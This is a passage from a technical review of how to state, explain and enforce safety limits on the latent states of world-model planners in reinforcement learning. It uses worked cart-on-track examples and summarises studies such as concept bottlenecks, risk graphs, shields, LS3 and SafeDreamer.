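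Exact labels are often hard to get, so the method uses intervals like those GPS or radar might supply. In the experiments, Mao and colleagues shifted each true value by a random amount and centred an interval on the result. They then drew 50 samples from the interval and trained the named features to match the samples' average. The interval was 0, 5 or 10% as wide as the quantity's full range. On a track 5 m long, a 10% interval would be 0.5 m wide, and its centre could be up to 0.25 m from the true position.

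The random shifts are positive as often as negative, so they largely cancel out over 60,000 training trajectories, but a constant sensor error would not. If the position sensor always read 0.2 m too low, the feature would too, and a limit of 2.0 m would let the cart go to 2.2 m.

The predictor also uses physical knowledge. A person supplies the equations of motion, and training estimates the unknown constants in them. For the cart on its track, the equations could be

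p′ = p + 0.5v, v′ = v + 0.5ka,

where k is the unknown strength of the motor and brakes. Because the constants have physical meanings, a person can compare them with known values. The learned constants were close to the true ones in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, while the true values for Donkey Car were unknown. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that predictions get worse if the equations leave out important effects, such as tyre slip. With a limit, that could be dangerous, because a car on a slippery road needs more distance to stop than the equations predict.

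One study compared two kinds of encoder. An intrinsic encoder maps an image directly to a latent state, with one part for the named quantities and another for everything else in the scene. An extrinsic encoder first learns a latent state for reconstructing images. That stage is then frozen, and a second network, in effect a nonlinear probe, learns to compute the named quantities from the latent state. Each kind of encoder had a continuous version and a discrete version, which had to choose from a codebook of 512 learned vectors.

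All four versions predicted the physical state over 30 steps more accurately than the baseline models. In Donkey Car, the discrete extrinsic version had the lowest and steadiest error of the extrinsic models. The continuous intrinsic version did about as well, and sometimes better, while the discrete intrinsic version was less stable.

A second test gave a different ranking. Mao and colleagues reconstructed images from the latent states and passed them to a previously trained controller. The table shows the results with 10% intervals, as the share of correct actions for Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and as the root-mean-square error of the action (lower is better) for Donkey Car.

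| Encoder | Cart Pole | Lunar Lander | Donkey Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic, continuous | 94.0% | 87.1% | 0.15 |
| Intrinsic, discrete | 87.2% | 78.3% | 0.32 |
| Extrinsic, continuous | 88.0% | 80.0% | 0.22 |
| Extrinsic, discrete | 92.5% | 84.5% | 0.19 |

The continuous intrinsic version came first in all three systems, although the discrete extrinsic version was more accurate at estimating the physical state from a single picture. The controller test measures whether the redrawn pictures keep what the controller needs, and a picture can look right even if the position estimate is wrong. For a limit, the error that matters is the one near the threshold, in metres or degrees, and neither the controller test nor an average over all states provides it.

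Peper and colleagues recommend combining every available kind of label, from exact values to ranges. For noisy or coarse labels, they suggest a smoothness loss that penalises the square of pₜ − 2pₜ₊₁ + pₜ₊₂. For the cart, the unsquared expression equals 0.25a, so the penalty is zero when the cart coasts and largest when it brakes fully. A strong smoothness loss could therefore make the position feature least accurate just as the cart brakes for the limit.

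### Concepts as a layer of the model

Many safety rules concern yes-or-no facts, such as whether a mug is in the microwave. A concept bottleneck model is a neural network that first predicts a list of such facts, called concepts, and then uses them to produce its answer:

c = f(x), y = g(c),

where x is the input, c the concepts and y the answer.

Balloch (2024), in *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, put such a layer inside a world model. The concepts replace most of the latent state, and the model predicts rewards and images from the resulting state. One extra loss trains the layer to predict the concepts correctly, and another pushes the representations of different concepts apart. The aim was to help an agent adapt to a changed environment without losing knowledge that still applied, not to enforce safety limits.

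On LIBERO-90, a set of robot manipulation tasks, the model classified concepts correctly 91.9% of the time on average. An error rate of about one in twelve is high for a condition that every state in a plan must satisfy. If the errors were independent, the chance of classifying one concept correctly in ten successive states would be 43%. An average can also hide failures on rare events. If a gripper touches a hot surface in 2% of images, a model that always predicts "no contact" is 98% accurate but useless for preventing contact.

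Nobody can name everything in a scene, so a latent state usually also needs a residual, a part for whatever is left unnamed. Peper and colleagues recommend a separate branch for it, and the intrinsic encoders of Mao and colleagues have one. A person can set limits on the named part, but a hazard nobody thought to name may be visible only in the residual.

### Naming features through rules

Andreoni and colleagues name the concepts in advance and use logical rules to give them meaning. Their encoder outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each concept in each square of the grid, such as how true it is that the agent is in that square. The predictor applies handwritten rules instead of learning them. One rule is that an agent moving right ends up one square to the right unless a wall or closed door is in the way.

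In Two Rooms, each training trajectory comes with three yes-or-no answers: whether the agent reached the goal, whether it stepped on lava, and whether the door opened. The training data contain no labels for individual squares or pictures, but the rules connect these answers to the pictures. For example, if a trajectory ends on lava after a move to the right, the square to the right of the agent's previous position must contain lava. Over many trajectories, the encoder can satisfy all the rules and answers if its "agent" output marks the agent and its "lava" output marks the lava.

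An encoder can also satisfy some rules in useless ways. One rule says that if the agent moves right and stays where it is, the next square is a wall. An encoder that never detects an agent satisfies this rule in every picture. Andreoni and colleagues therefore let training adjust the conclusion of such a rule but not its premise. They also keep the outputs from settling near 0 or 1 too early. With 3,200 trajectories, the full method reached an F1 of 1.00 on real pictures. The score fell to 0.25 when training could also adjust the premise, and to 0.63 when outputs could settle early. An adapted version of an earlier method, NeSy-MM, received the same rules and answers but scored only 0.78, so the rules and answers alone don't explain the full method's score.

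With 50 trajectories, the full method still scored 0.98. The linear probe on LeWorldModel did as well on real pictures, but it learned from the true contents of every square in up to 300 trajectories. The rules replaced many labels, but they had to specify exactly how the environment works.

The named concepts remained accurate over 40 predicted steps because the predictor applied the correct rules to an almost perfect starting state. Planning also improved. In a version of Two Rooms with a button and a door but no lava, the method solved all test cases, while LeWorldModel solved 37.8%. With lava added, the method solved 96.3%. In another version, where the door opened and closed at every step, the method solved 94.9% after a person replaced the transition rules. LeWorldModel solved 7.2%, but it received neither the new rules nor new training, so that comparison mainly shows how easy it is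 to edit written rules.

A person could add a limit in the same language, for example that the agent must never be in a square next to lava. The guarantee would be only as good as the encoder and the rules. Andreoni and colleagues assume complete rules, no randomness, and pictures that show everything relevant. They warn that weaker rules may allow shortcuts, where an encoder satisfies every rule but gives a concept the wrong meaning. For example, if no rule or answer distinguished the button from the goal, the encoder could swap the two names.

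Another difference is that position is measured in squares in Two Rooms and in metres for the cart. One could divide the track into 0.1 m segments, but combining named concepts with continuous quantities is still future work.

### Features that carry more than their name

A named feature can predict its concept correctly and still carry other information, which is called leakage. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) traces leakage to the usual training objective, which requires each feature to contain its concept but does not require it to exclude other information.

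Suppose a feature z represents the concept "the cart is past 2.0 m", with positive values meaning yes and negative values meaning no. The size of z has no assigned meaning, so it could depend on the lighting. At 1.9 m, z might be −3 by day and −0.5 in the evening. The sign is correct both times, so a limit of z ≤ 0 works. But if someone requires z ≤ −1 to leave a margin, the planner accepts this position by day and rejects it in the evening.

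To measure leakage, Almudévar and colleagues left some factors in their pictures unnamed and calculated how much of the uncertainty about these factors the features removed, beyond what the concepts themselves revealed. Their remedy, the minimal concept bottleneck model, adds a loss for any difference between a feature and the value that its concept alone would predict. For a continuous concept c, this loss is in effect

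(z − 3c)²,

so anything in z besides c increases it. If c is the cart's position in metres, the loss also fixes the feature's sign and scale, and "at most 2.0 m" becomes "z at most 6".

One of their datasets shows a robot arm holding an object, and the task is to identify the object's shape.

| Model | Leakage of an unnamed factor used in the task | Leakage of an unnamed factor not used in the task | Task accuracy |
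|---|---|---|---|
| No concepts | 35.0% | 11.3% | 100.0% |
| Ordinary concept bottleneck | 28.1% | 7.4% | 99.9% |
| Minimal, weak penalty | 10.7% | 0.0% | 92.7% |
| Minimal, medium penalty | 6.7% | 0.0% | 46.0% |
| Minimal, strong penalty | 0.0% | 0.0% | 24.9% |

All the concept models still predicted the concepts perfectly. Task accuracy fell because the task needed information that none of the named concepts covered, and the ordinary model had been getting it through leakage. On CIFAR-10, a set of everyday photographs, even the strong penalty reduced leakage only from 18.5% to 17.6%.

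These were image classifiers. A world model needs even more unnamed information, since it has to predict how the whole scene changes, so a strong penalty on every feature would probably damage its predictions. Almudévar and colleagues suggest adding a separate feature for the unnamed information, much like the residual in a world model, but leave this to future work.

For a safety limit, it helps to apply the threshold to the predicted concept, in its own units, rather than to the raw feature. In the example above, that would mean predicting the position in metres and allowing a margin of 0.1 m. The probe that predicts position can learn to ignore the light if its labelled pictures include different lighting and the latent state contains enough information to tell light and position apart.

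### Whether named concepts help people

Named features are supposed to let a person notice when the model has misread a situation. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) tested this in two experiments with 705 participants in total. In the first, people judged whether emails were fraudulent, using concepts such as "time pressure". In the second, they told apart two species of sparrow, using concepts such as "striped chest". Each person judged ten items, of which the model answered eight correctly.

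| Help from the model | Accuracy, emails | Accuracy, sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Answer only | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and concepts that people could change | 83% | 83% |

Showing concepts improved people's accuracy over no help in both experiments. The improvement over showing the model's answer alone was small and not statistically significant. When the model's answer was wrong, people in the email experiment did better if they saw the concepts (68% against 55%), but there was no significant difference in the sparrow experiment.

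About a third of the people who could change the concepts never did. Among the rest, accuracy in the sparrow experiment was 86%, significantly better than with the answer alone. Bogani and colleagues note that these people may simply have been more motivated, though selecting people the same way made no difference in the email experiment. They conclude that concepts are most useful when people find the task difficult, can easily check the concepts, and use them.

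Someone who can see the cart can easily check a position in metres. But people corrected only 22% of the model's wrongly detected concepts in the email experiment and 33% in the sparrow experiment, even though they had unlimited time and only six concepts to check. A person supervising a planner that checks hundreds of predicted states before each action would have far less chance to catch an error.

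## Explaining risk in terms of state features

A person supervising an agent could instead read a short summary of which features currently make a situation risky. *Feature-Based Interpretable Reinforcement Learning based on State-Transition Models* (Davoodi and Komeili, 2021) proposed an early method for producing such summaries. The method needs a log of past interactions with the environment and a definition of failure, but not access to the agent's policy, so it works with any kind of agent.

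### From a log to a direction of risk

The method first turns the log into a graph. Each node stands for a group of similar states, and an edge from one node to another means the log contains at least one transition from the first group to the second. If a new state lies within distance ε (the merging radius) of an existing node's representative state, it joins that node. Otherwise it starts a new one.

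The method then marks the risky nodes. A node is risky if it contains at least one fatal state, such as a crash, or if all its outgoing edges lead to risky nodes. The method applies the second rule repeatedly until it finds no more risky nodes. Davoodi and Komeili call a state supercritical if no known behaviour from it avoids a fatal state. For example, if passing 2.0 m is fatal for the cart, then being at 1.7 m with a speed of 1.0 m/s is supercritical because the cart can no longer stop in time.

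To explain the current state, the method collects all nodes within n steps of it and fits a linear model that separates the risky nodes from the others. The model's weights, one for each feature, form a vector g, the direction of risk. A positive weight means that, near the current state, risk rises with that feature.

At speeds up to 1 m/s, the cart can brake to a stop within one step, so a state is risky exactly when p + 0.5v is more than 2.0. A linear model with g = (1, 0.5) could perfectly separate the risky states from the safe ones at these speeds. An extra 0.1 m of position would then count as much as an extra 0.2 m/s of speed.

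The merging radius ε affects which nodes count as risky. If ε is too small, hardly any states merge and each run becomes a separate chain. Every state in a run that ended in a crash then looks supercritical, even the cart's starting position at 1.2 m, because the graph contains no other path from it. If ε is too large, a node can combine states that differ in safety. Suppose one node contains two states with the cart at 1.7 m, one moving at 0.2 m/s and the other at 1.0 m/s. The slower cart can stop at 1.8 m, so the node has a safe exit and the method treats the faster cart as safe too.

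Choosing n involves a similar compromise. If n is small, the method detects danger only when the agent is very close to it, but if n is large, the collected states may be too varied for one linear model to describe. Davoodi and Komeili found the results relatively sensitive to n, although the range of useful values was small and easy to search.

They also found that some features make poor explanations even when their weights are large. They call a feature actionable if a person can think of a series of actions that would change it in a fairly predictable way. The cart's speed is actionable because braking lowers it. If an environment has no actionable features, someone has to construct them from the original ones.

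### Four tests with very different amounts of data

Davoodi and Komeili tried the method on two simulated machines, a grid game, and hospital records. The last column of the table gives the number of records per node.

| Test | Records | Nodes | Records per node |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker | about 600,000 | about 150,000 | 4 |
| Lunar lander | about 400,000 | about 4,000 | 100 |
| Lava grid | 1,000,000 | 42 | about 24,000 |
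| Sepsis patients | about 270,000 | about 170,000 | 1.6 |

In the walker's graph, about 900 nodes were risky. In one example, the actionable features with the largest weights were the angle and speed of the front leg's hip joint. Davoodi and Komeili took this to mean that swinging the leg further and faster would make the robot fall on its face, which agrees with intuition. But across a whole run, some of the largest weights were on the robot's laser distance readings, which did not help explain why it fell, so a person who knew the environment had to decide which weights to ignore.

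They also compared three versions of the walker's agent, trained for different lengths of time, by plotting how many steps each was from the nearest risky node. The plots differed noticeably, as they did for the lunar lander. This suggests that the graph contains useful information about danger, but the comparison tests the distance to risk, not whether g points in the right direction.

In the lava grid, the agent sees the terrain type of 25 nearby squares. An explanation such as "make this square more like lava" would be useless, so Davoodi and Komeili used the agent's x and y coordinates as actionable features. From the starting position, the method found no risky state within ten steps, so it gave no direction of risk.

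Davoodi and Komeili compared this with LIME, a general method that makes small changes to an input and fits a linear model to the resulting outputs. LIME gave g = (53.74, 0), which points right, towards lava on the other side of a wall, so the agent could not move that way. They call this an extreme case, but it shows why an explanation of risk has to account for which states the agent can reach.

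For the hospital test, they used records of intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each record contained 47 health measurements for a four-hour period. Some patients died after reaching states from which others recovered, so a yes-or-no definition of risk no longer worked. Instead, the initial risk of a node was

R₀ = 0.5 + (records in which the patient died) ÷ (2 × all records in the node),

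or 0 if the node contained no deaths. The method then moved each node's risk 1% of the way towards an average of the risks of the nodes that followed it, and repeated this 50 times.

The result is not a probability of death, because a node that starts at 0 can't rise above about 0.39 in 50 updates, even if every recorded continuation leads straight to a death. Also, with 270,000 records in 170,000 nodes, at least 70,000 nodes must contain only one record. If that record is a death, the node's initial risk is 1, however unusual the case.

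Davoodi and Komeili plotted the risk for two patients. For the one who died, the risk was visible before death. They wrote that they "refrain from claiming success" because they had no robust way to check the result. Testing the directions of risk would have required experiments on patients, which may be impossible for ethical reasons.

Kolonin (2026), in *Interpretable experiential learning based on state history and global feedback*, built a similar graph to choose actions in the video game Breakout. The graph stores how often each transition has occurred, and the program ignores transitions with counts below a minimum that the user can set. A risk graph with the same setting could at least show when there is too little data to explain a state.

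### From an explanation to a limit

Davoodi and Komeili's method describes danger but does not change the agent's actions, whereas a latent state constraint makes the planner reject plans that violate it. The method also starts from features that already have meanings, such as joint angles, so a world model would first need named features or a probe to supply them. Davoodi and Komeili suggest that a neural network could replace the graph, and a world model's predictor could play that role.

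A person could still use the linear model to propose a limit. The weights alone are not enough, because they give a direction but no threshold. The model's constant term supplies the threshold, which for the cart gives

p + 0.5v ≤ 2.0.

This is better than a limit on position alone, because it also rejects the supercritical state at 1.7 m and 1.0 m/s.

But the model is accurate only near the states used to fit it. At 2.0 m/s, the cart needs two steps to stop and covers 1.5 m. If it is at 0.9 m, the sum is 1.9, which is within the limit, but the cart will reach 2.4 m even if it brakes as hard as possible.

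The limit fails in a worse way when risk reverses direction. In one run of the least-trained lunar lander agent, almost all the weights changed sign for part of the flight. Davoodi and Komeili explain that the spacecraft's tilt had changed, so the danger switched from tipping too far one way to tipping too far the other.

Suppose the lander crashes if it tilts more than 20° either way. When it leans 15° to the right, the linear model might give the limit "tilt at most 20°". If leftward tilts are negative, −40° also satisfies this limit, even though the lander would crash. Fitting the model to both sides at once doesn't help, because no single threshold on tilt separates −40° and 40° from 0°.

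The solution is to set two limits, or one limit on the absolute value of the tilt. However, someone has to recognise that tilting too far either way is dangerous, and the log must contain crashes from both directions. Limiting the absolute value of a learned feature would also require the feature to be zero when the lander is upright. If the feature were 1 + 0.1 × tilt, its absolute value would be smallest at −10°.

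### Explaining a rule that blocks actions

*Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty et al., 2026) combines explanation with enforcement. It starts from a shield, a program that blocks any action whose risk exceeds a threshold chosen by the user. The shield uses a given model of the environment to calculate each action's risk, defined as the probability of a violation within a set number of steps if the agent behaves as safely as possible afterwards.

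States fall into four kinds. In a safe state every action is allowed, and in a critical state only some are. In a dangerous state no violation has occurred yet, but every action is too risky, so the shield allows only the least risky one. In an unsafe state a violation has already occurred. With a threshold of zero, the cart at 1.2 m and 1.0 m/s is in a critical state, because it must brake at 0.8 m/s² or harder to stay within the limit. If it coasts, it reaches 1.7 m at the same speed and is then in a dangerous state.

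A shield is usually a large table that people can't easily read. Rieder and colleagues therefore generate decision trees, which are series of simple questions about features. One tree shows why a state belongs to its category, and another shows which actions are allowed there. If a user asks about a blocked action, a third diagram shows how the action could lead to a violation.

In one example from Rieder and colleagues, an aircraft on a taxiway must keep its heading within 20° of the centreline's direction and stay within 0.8 m of the line. Deviating to either side is dangerous, so they gave the tree-learning program the absolute values of both errors, which lets a single question cover left and right. The shield had 1,105 entries, while the tree that sorts states into categories had 21 nodes.

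Unlike the direction of risk, these trees describe the shield exactly and cover every state in the model. But a person has to supply the model and, in harder cases, useful features such as braking distance. The shield also depends on the model's accuracy. On a simulated three-lane highway, a shielded agent still crashed a few times during training because the model was not fully accurate. Rieder and colleagues measured explainability by the size of the trees and left a user study to future work.

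In *D'BEAST*, Irfan, Khatim and Arief (2026) also explain decisions from logs, but they trace a decision to past events rather than state features. They trained a simulated driving agent that stores its estimate of each action's value in a table, then replayed the training log without certain bad experiences. In one case, the agent braked and steered left at a junction because driving straight on had taken it off the road in training episode 435. Without that experience, the agent preferred to drive straight on.

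They trained agents without the bad experiences, or without the penalties for them, and examined 47 decisions these agents made shortly before failing. In 46 cases, changing a small group of experiences, often just one, made the original agent choose the failing agent's action. This is stronger evidence than a plausible set of weights, because it shows that the experiences affected the choice. Such evidence would be harder to obtain for a neural network, where one training example can influence the values of many states.

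### Do explanations help people notice danger?

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) covers work published up to 2024, including Davoodi and Komeili's method. Of 238 papers in the field, only 55 tested their method with users, and only 55 compared it with other methods for explaining agents.

Shefin, Le and colleagues (2024) ran the most relevant test in *xSRL*. They asked 270 people to judge an agent that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles, while an attacker sometimes forced it to take harmful actions. One group saw estimates of future reward and future risk at particular moments, another saw a graph summarising the agent's behaviour, and a third saw the graph with the estimates added. Participants answered questions about what the agent would do, why, and whether it would reach the goal safely.

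| Explanation | Correct answers, unprotected agents | Correct answers, agents with a safety mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates at particular moments | 48% | 69% |
| Graph of behaviour | 60% | 74% |
| Graph with estimates | 60% | 77% |

Participants understood unsafe agents less well than safe ones, although understanding matters most when an agent is unsafe. Adding risk estimates to the graph made no difference for the unsafe agents. Participants also had to pick the safer of two agents, which they would get right half the time by guessing. The share who chose correctly ranged from 40% to 93% across groups. Both extremes came from groups that saw only the risk estimates, for agents with different safety mechanisms. The study can't show how much the explanations helped, because every group received them and everyone had watched videos in which the unprotected agent failed under attack and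 the protected one succeeded.

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim et al., 2025) did include such a group. Its 70 participants watched an agent fail to make coffee in a simple game and had to work out what had changed in the agent's surroundings. They identified the cause 65% of the time with images from a world model showing what the agent would have needed to see to act correctly, compared with 27% without them. Participants knew that something had gone wrong, so the study tested diagnosis rather than the ability to spot danger in advance. The explanations also increased people's trust in the system, even though the agent failed in all four scenarios.

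Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, tested whether 100 people could tell which of four goals an agent was pursuing in the game Ms. Pacman. Of the four types of explanation tested, the one closest to a list of feature weights highlighted the parts of the picture that most influenced the next action. People who saw it were right 22.5% of the time, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. They were confident or very confident in almost half of their answers, but these confident answers were no more accurate than guesses.

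One of the agents was trying to lose lives as quickly as possible. When shown the highlighted pictures, people most often answered that it was trying to eat dots. They did better with videos of the agent's behaviour in similar situations, answering correctly 53% of the time overall, but they recognised the life-losing agent only 45% of the time. None of these studies tested Davoodi and Komeili's direction of risk or asked people to use an explanation to set a limit.

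## Stating a limit on the latent state and enforcing it in the planner

To enforce a limit, a planner needs a condition it can check on every predicted latent state ẑ. The condition can apply to one feature, a quantity computed from many features, or a learned score with no physical unit. This choice determines which labels are needed and how easily a person can change the limit.

### Five forms of limit

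The simplest constraint is a bound on a named feature. If the feature f = 1 − 0.5p encodes the cart's position p, lowering the position limit from 2.0 m to 1.8 m means changing the constraint from f ≥ 0 to f ≥ 0.1. This works as long as f does not also encode other information, such as the lighting.

A bound on a decoded quantity does not need a separate feature. For a linear probe with weights w and offset b, the condition is

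w·ẑ + b ≤ 2.0.

*JEPA-Shield* (Kim, Yuceel and colleagues, 2026) uses a nonlinear version. It freezes a trained LeWorldModel and trains a second network to turn the model's rollouts into the future positions and headings of a simulated car or tractor-trailer. Because this second network is trained on predicted latent states, it can learn to correct some of the world model's errors. It also receives the planned speeds and steering angles, which alone determine much of a car's movement, so the experiments don't show how much the latent state contributes.

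A limit can also relate two quantities, such as q − p ≥ 1.0 to keep the cart 1 m from a person at position q. In the tractor-trailer task, one limit restricts the angle between the tractor's and trailer's headings, because too sharp an angle jackknifes the vehicle. Another decoder marks the unsafe areas in the current image, and the planner checks the vehicle's predicted outline against them. Both decoders use the same frame of reference, which avoids the mismatched units that can arise between controllable and uncontrollable features. But the map of unsafe areas stays fixed for the whole plan, so it suits stationary obstacles such as parked cars better than moving ones such as pedestrians.

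A learned cost replaces the physical quantity with a network ĉ that predicts the cost of each latent state. The planner requires the discounted sum to stay below a budget:

ĉ(ẑ₁) + γĉ(ẑ₂) + γ²ĉ(ẑ₃) + … < d.

A failure classifier gives each state a score s(ẑ), and the planner requires s(ẑ) ≥ η. In *Pixels to Proofs*, Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) use this form to keep a cube below a height limit and a robot arm's joint within an angle limit. They place the objects in many configurations in a simulator, label each configuration with the known rule, and train the classifier on the encoder's output for the resulting images. This produces examples of failure without the robot having to fail. But applying the height rule requires the cube's height from the simulator. A probe trained to predict that height would have used the same data and left the limit adjustable.

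| Form of limit | Labels needed | What a person can inspect | How to change the distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named feature | A few measured positions | The limit and the predicted position | Change the threshold |
| Decoded quantity | More measured positions | The limit and the predicted position | Change the threshold |
| Relation | Positions of both objects | The required and predicted gap | Change the threshold |
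| Learned cost | Costs, including those of violations | A predicted total | Supply new costs and retrain |
| Failure classifier | Safe and unsafe examples | A score | Supply new labels and retrain |

A person can still lower d or raise η to make the planner more cautious, but can't tell how many centimetres that adds to the margin. If the encoder is frozen, a new limit requires training only a new classifier, which is a small network. If the cost predictions also helped to train the encoder, the whole world model may need more training. Some methods don't use physical quantities and instead define the limit with an image of the situation to avoid.

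### Rejecting plans and ranking them

The choice of enforcement method matters even if every prediction is correct. Suppose the cart starts at 1.2 m with a speed of 1.0 m/s, and the planner earns one point per metre of its position after three steps. It compares four plans:

| Accelerations (m/s²) | Position after steps 1, 2 and 3 (m) | Largest overshoot (m) |
|---|---|---|
| +1, +1, +1 | 1.70, 2.45, 3.45 | 1.45 |
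| 0, 0, 0 | 1.70, 2.20, 2.70 | 0.70 |
| −1, −1, −1 | 1.70, 1.95, 1.95 | 0 |
| −2, 0, 0 | 1.70, 1.70, 1.70 | 0 |

The most direct method rejects every plan that the model predicts will break the limit, then picks the best of the rest. Here the planner rejects the first two plans, which break the limit at step two, and chooses (−1, −1, −1) because it ends 25 cm further along than (−2, 0, 0).

Rejecting plans works only if enough of the sampled plans are acceptable. If the planner draws each acceleration uniformly between −2 and +1, about 27% of plans stay within the limit, or roughly 80 out of 300. If the cart starts at 1.45 m instead, the share falls to about 4%, or 13 plans. From 1.5 m, the cart can still stop at exactly 2.0 m, but only if the first acceleration is exactly −2, which a uniform draw will practically never produce. A planner can therefore fail to find an acceptable plan even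 though one exists.

If every sampled plan violates the limit, pure rejection has no plan to return. Some planners average their samples, weighting each plan by its score divided by the sum of all scores. If violators score zero, that sum is zero in this case and the weights are undefined, as Kim, Yuceel and colleagues point out. The agent then needs some other rule, such as braking.

*Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes how the constrained cross-entropy method chooses which samples to keep. If enough samples meet the constraint, the method keeps the ones with the highest rewards. Otherwise it keeps the samples with the lowest costs, whatever their rewards. With the cart at 1.45 m and 30 plans to keep, it would keep the 13 acceptable plans and the 17 that violate the limit least. The next round of sampled plans would then brake harder.

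When there are several limits, *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023) ranks plans first by the number of limits they violate, then by the size of the violations, and only then by reward. This ranks a plan that breaks one limit by a metre above a plan that breaks two by a centimetre each, which may not be what a person wants.

Ranking always returns a plan, even if the final round contains no acceptable one. In that case, it returns the plan with the smallest violation found so far, so the agent should check the plan again before carrying it out.

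Another option is to repair unsafe plans. *Safe Model Predictive Diffusion with Shielding* (Kim, Majd and colleagues, 2025) describes two common ways to do this. Guidance pushes a planned path towards safe regions, and projection moves each unsafe state to a safe one. Guidance can produce paths that the robot cannot follow, and projection can take a lot of computation. Editing positions directly can also produce an impossible path. Once the cart has coasted to 1.7 m, changing its next predicted position from 2.2 m to 2.0 m makes the planned path acceptable, but no acceleration can achieve it.

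### Why an average of safe plans can be unsafe

Sampling planners often execute the average of their best plans, and this average can break a limit that every one of those plans meets.

The cart does not have this problem with the plain limit of 2.0 m. Its positions depend linearly on its accelerations, so averaging two plans also averages their positions. The average of the two safe plans is (−1.5, −0.5, −0.5), which takes the cart to 1.825 m.

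Now suppose that a door swings across the track between 1.75 m and 1.90 m at the end of the third step. One plan puts the cart past the door at 1.95 m and the other stops short of it at 1.70 m, but their average puts the cart in the door's path. The same thing happens when one plan steers left around a post and another steers right. With a learned predictor, the average of two plans can break even a simple upper bound that both plans satisfy, because averaging the actions does not necessarily average the predicted positions.

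Kim, Majd and colleagues point out that filtering the samples therefore isn't enough. The planner also has to check the average or execute a plan it has already checked. Kim, Yuceel and colleagues apply their safety check to each candidate and to the final average.

### Penalties, fixed and adjustable

A finite penalty lowers the scores of plans that violate the limit but doesn't rule them out. Suppose the score is the cart's final position minus c times its largest overshoot. With c = 0.5, full acceleration beats (−1, −1, −1) by 2.73 to 1.95. With c = 1.05, coasting wins by 1.97 to 1.95. The plan (−1, −1, −1) comes first only when c exceeds about 1.07.

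If the planner had not sampled that plan, c would have to exceed 1.43 for (−2, 0, 0) to beat coasting. How large the penalty must be thus depends partly on which plans the sampler draws. If every sampled plan violates the limit, the planner returns whichever one scores best. *DualShield* (2026), a method for automated driving, includes a second safety check because a planner guided by a soft penalty may still give up some safety for better performance.

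A Lagrange multiplier is a penalty weight that training adjusts. After each run or batch of runs, the update is

λ ← max(0, λ + α(C − d)),

where C is the cost that occurred, d is the budget and α sets the size of the adjustment. The weight rises when the agent exceeds its budget and falls when it stays below it.

Suppose the cart's cost is its overshoot in metres, and training starts with λ = 0.5, α = 0.1 and d = 0. The cart accelerates past the limit four times, and each time λ rises by 0.145. The penalty becomes large enough to keep the cart within the limit only after these four violations, when λ has reached 1.08.

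With a budget of d = 0.1, the violations never stop. Each safe run lowers λ by 0.01 until the planner chooses coasting again, and the resulting overshoot of 0.7 m raises λ by 0.06. The cart eventually breaks the limit in one run out of seven, so the average overshoot is exactly 0.1 m. This meets the budget on average, which is what the multiplier is designed to do. While the planner is choosing a plan, λ is a fixed penalty, so if no sampled plan is feasible, the planner again returns one that breaks the limit, and λ rises only afterwards.

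*Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Gorbov, Latyshev and Panov, 2026) combines fixed penalties with a multiplier to train two policies, one that sets intermediate goals and one that pursues them. The method checks the second policy's safety at one randomly chosen step of each imagined path, because adding up the costs of all the steps made training less stable. This gives a fair estimate of average risk. But if a path has a collision at one step in ten, the check will miss it nine times out of ten, so it would be a poor way to enforce a limit at every step.

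### Early planners with learned safety costs

Most planners of this kind limit a learned cost or the output of a failure classifier, and their latent states aren't disentangled. Experiments with these planners show how well the enforcement works, but they don't test limits on named features.

*Constrained Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) plans with an ensemble of learned models, using only signals that indicate whether a violation has occurred. *LS3* (Latent Space Safe Sets; Wilcox, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) moves this kind of planning into a latent state. Its encoder, a β-variational autoencoder, turns a camera image into 32 numbers. This type of network is often used to separate features, but LS3 sets β, which controls the pressure to separate them, to only one millionth.

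LS3 requires each state in a plan to have at most a 20% chance of violating a constraint, according to a failure classifier, and the last state to resemble states from which the agent has previously completed the task. The first condition is loose, because if five states each carried an independent 20% risk, the chance of at least one violation would be 67%.

The planner gives large negative rewards to plans that violate the limit, which in practice ranks them last. If no plan satisfies the condition on the last state, the planner multiplies the required score by 0.8 and starts again. This keeps the robot moving, but it relaxes a safety condition when that condition is hard to meet.

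During training, LS3 violated constraints at a rate of 0.5% in a navigation task, 10.2% in a task with a simulated arm and 10.7% in a block-pushing task. Without the condition on the last state, the rates were 1.9%, 24.7% and 12.2%. A method with a fixed penalty and no planner had a lower rate on block pushing, 3.3%, but it completed the task in only 43% of episodes, compared with 65% for LS3. Wilcox and colleagues suggest that it had fewer violations because it spent less time near the danger.

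*SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) added a cost predictor to DreamerV3, a widely used world model. One version plans with the constrained cross-entropy method. It scales a plan's predicted cost in proportion to the length of a full episode and compares the result with the budget. In an episode of 1,000 steps, one predicted violation in a ten-step plan counts as about 100. A second version also uses a Lagrange multiplier to rank the acceptable plans.

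A third version uses the world model only to train a policy, which then acts without planning. The best-known result comes from this version, which earned about as much reward as LAMBDA, an earlier world-model method, with 94.3% lower penalties for safety violations. The comparison used five image-based tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks with hazards. The planning version did better in a task with moving obstacles but struggled to find the best way to push a box. Huang and colleagues also found that the size of the latent state and the image-reconstruction loss strongly affected safety, which suggests that the planner depended on details the encoder might otherwise have dropped.

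### SPOWL's moving threshold

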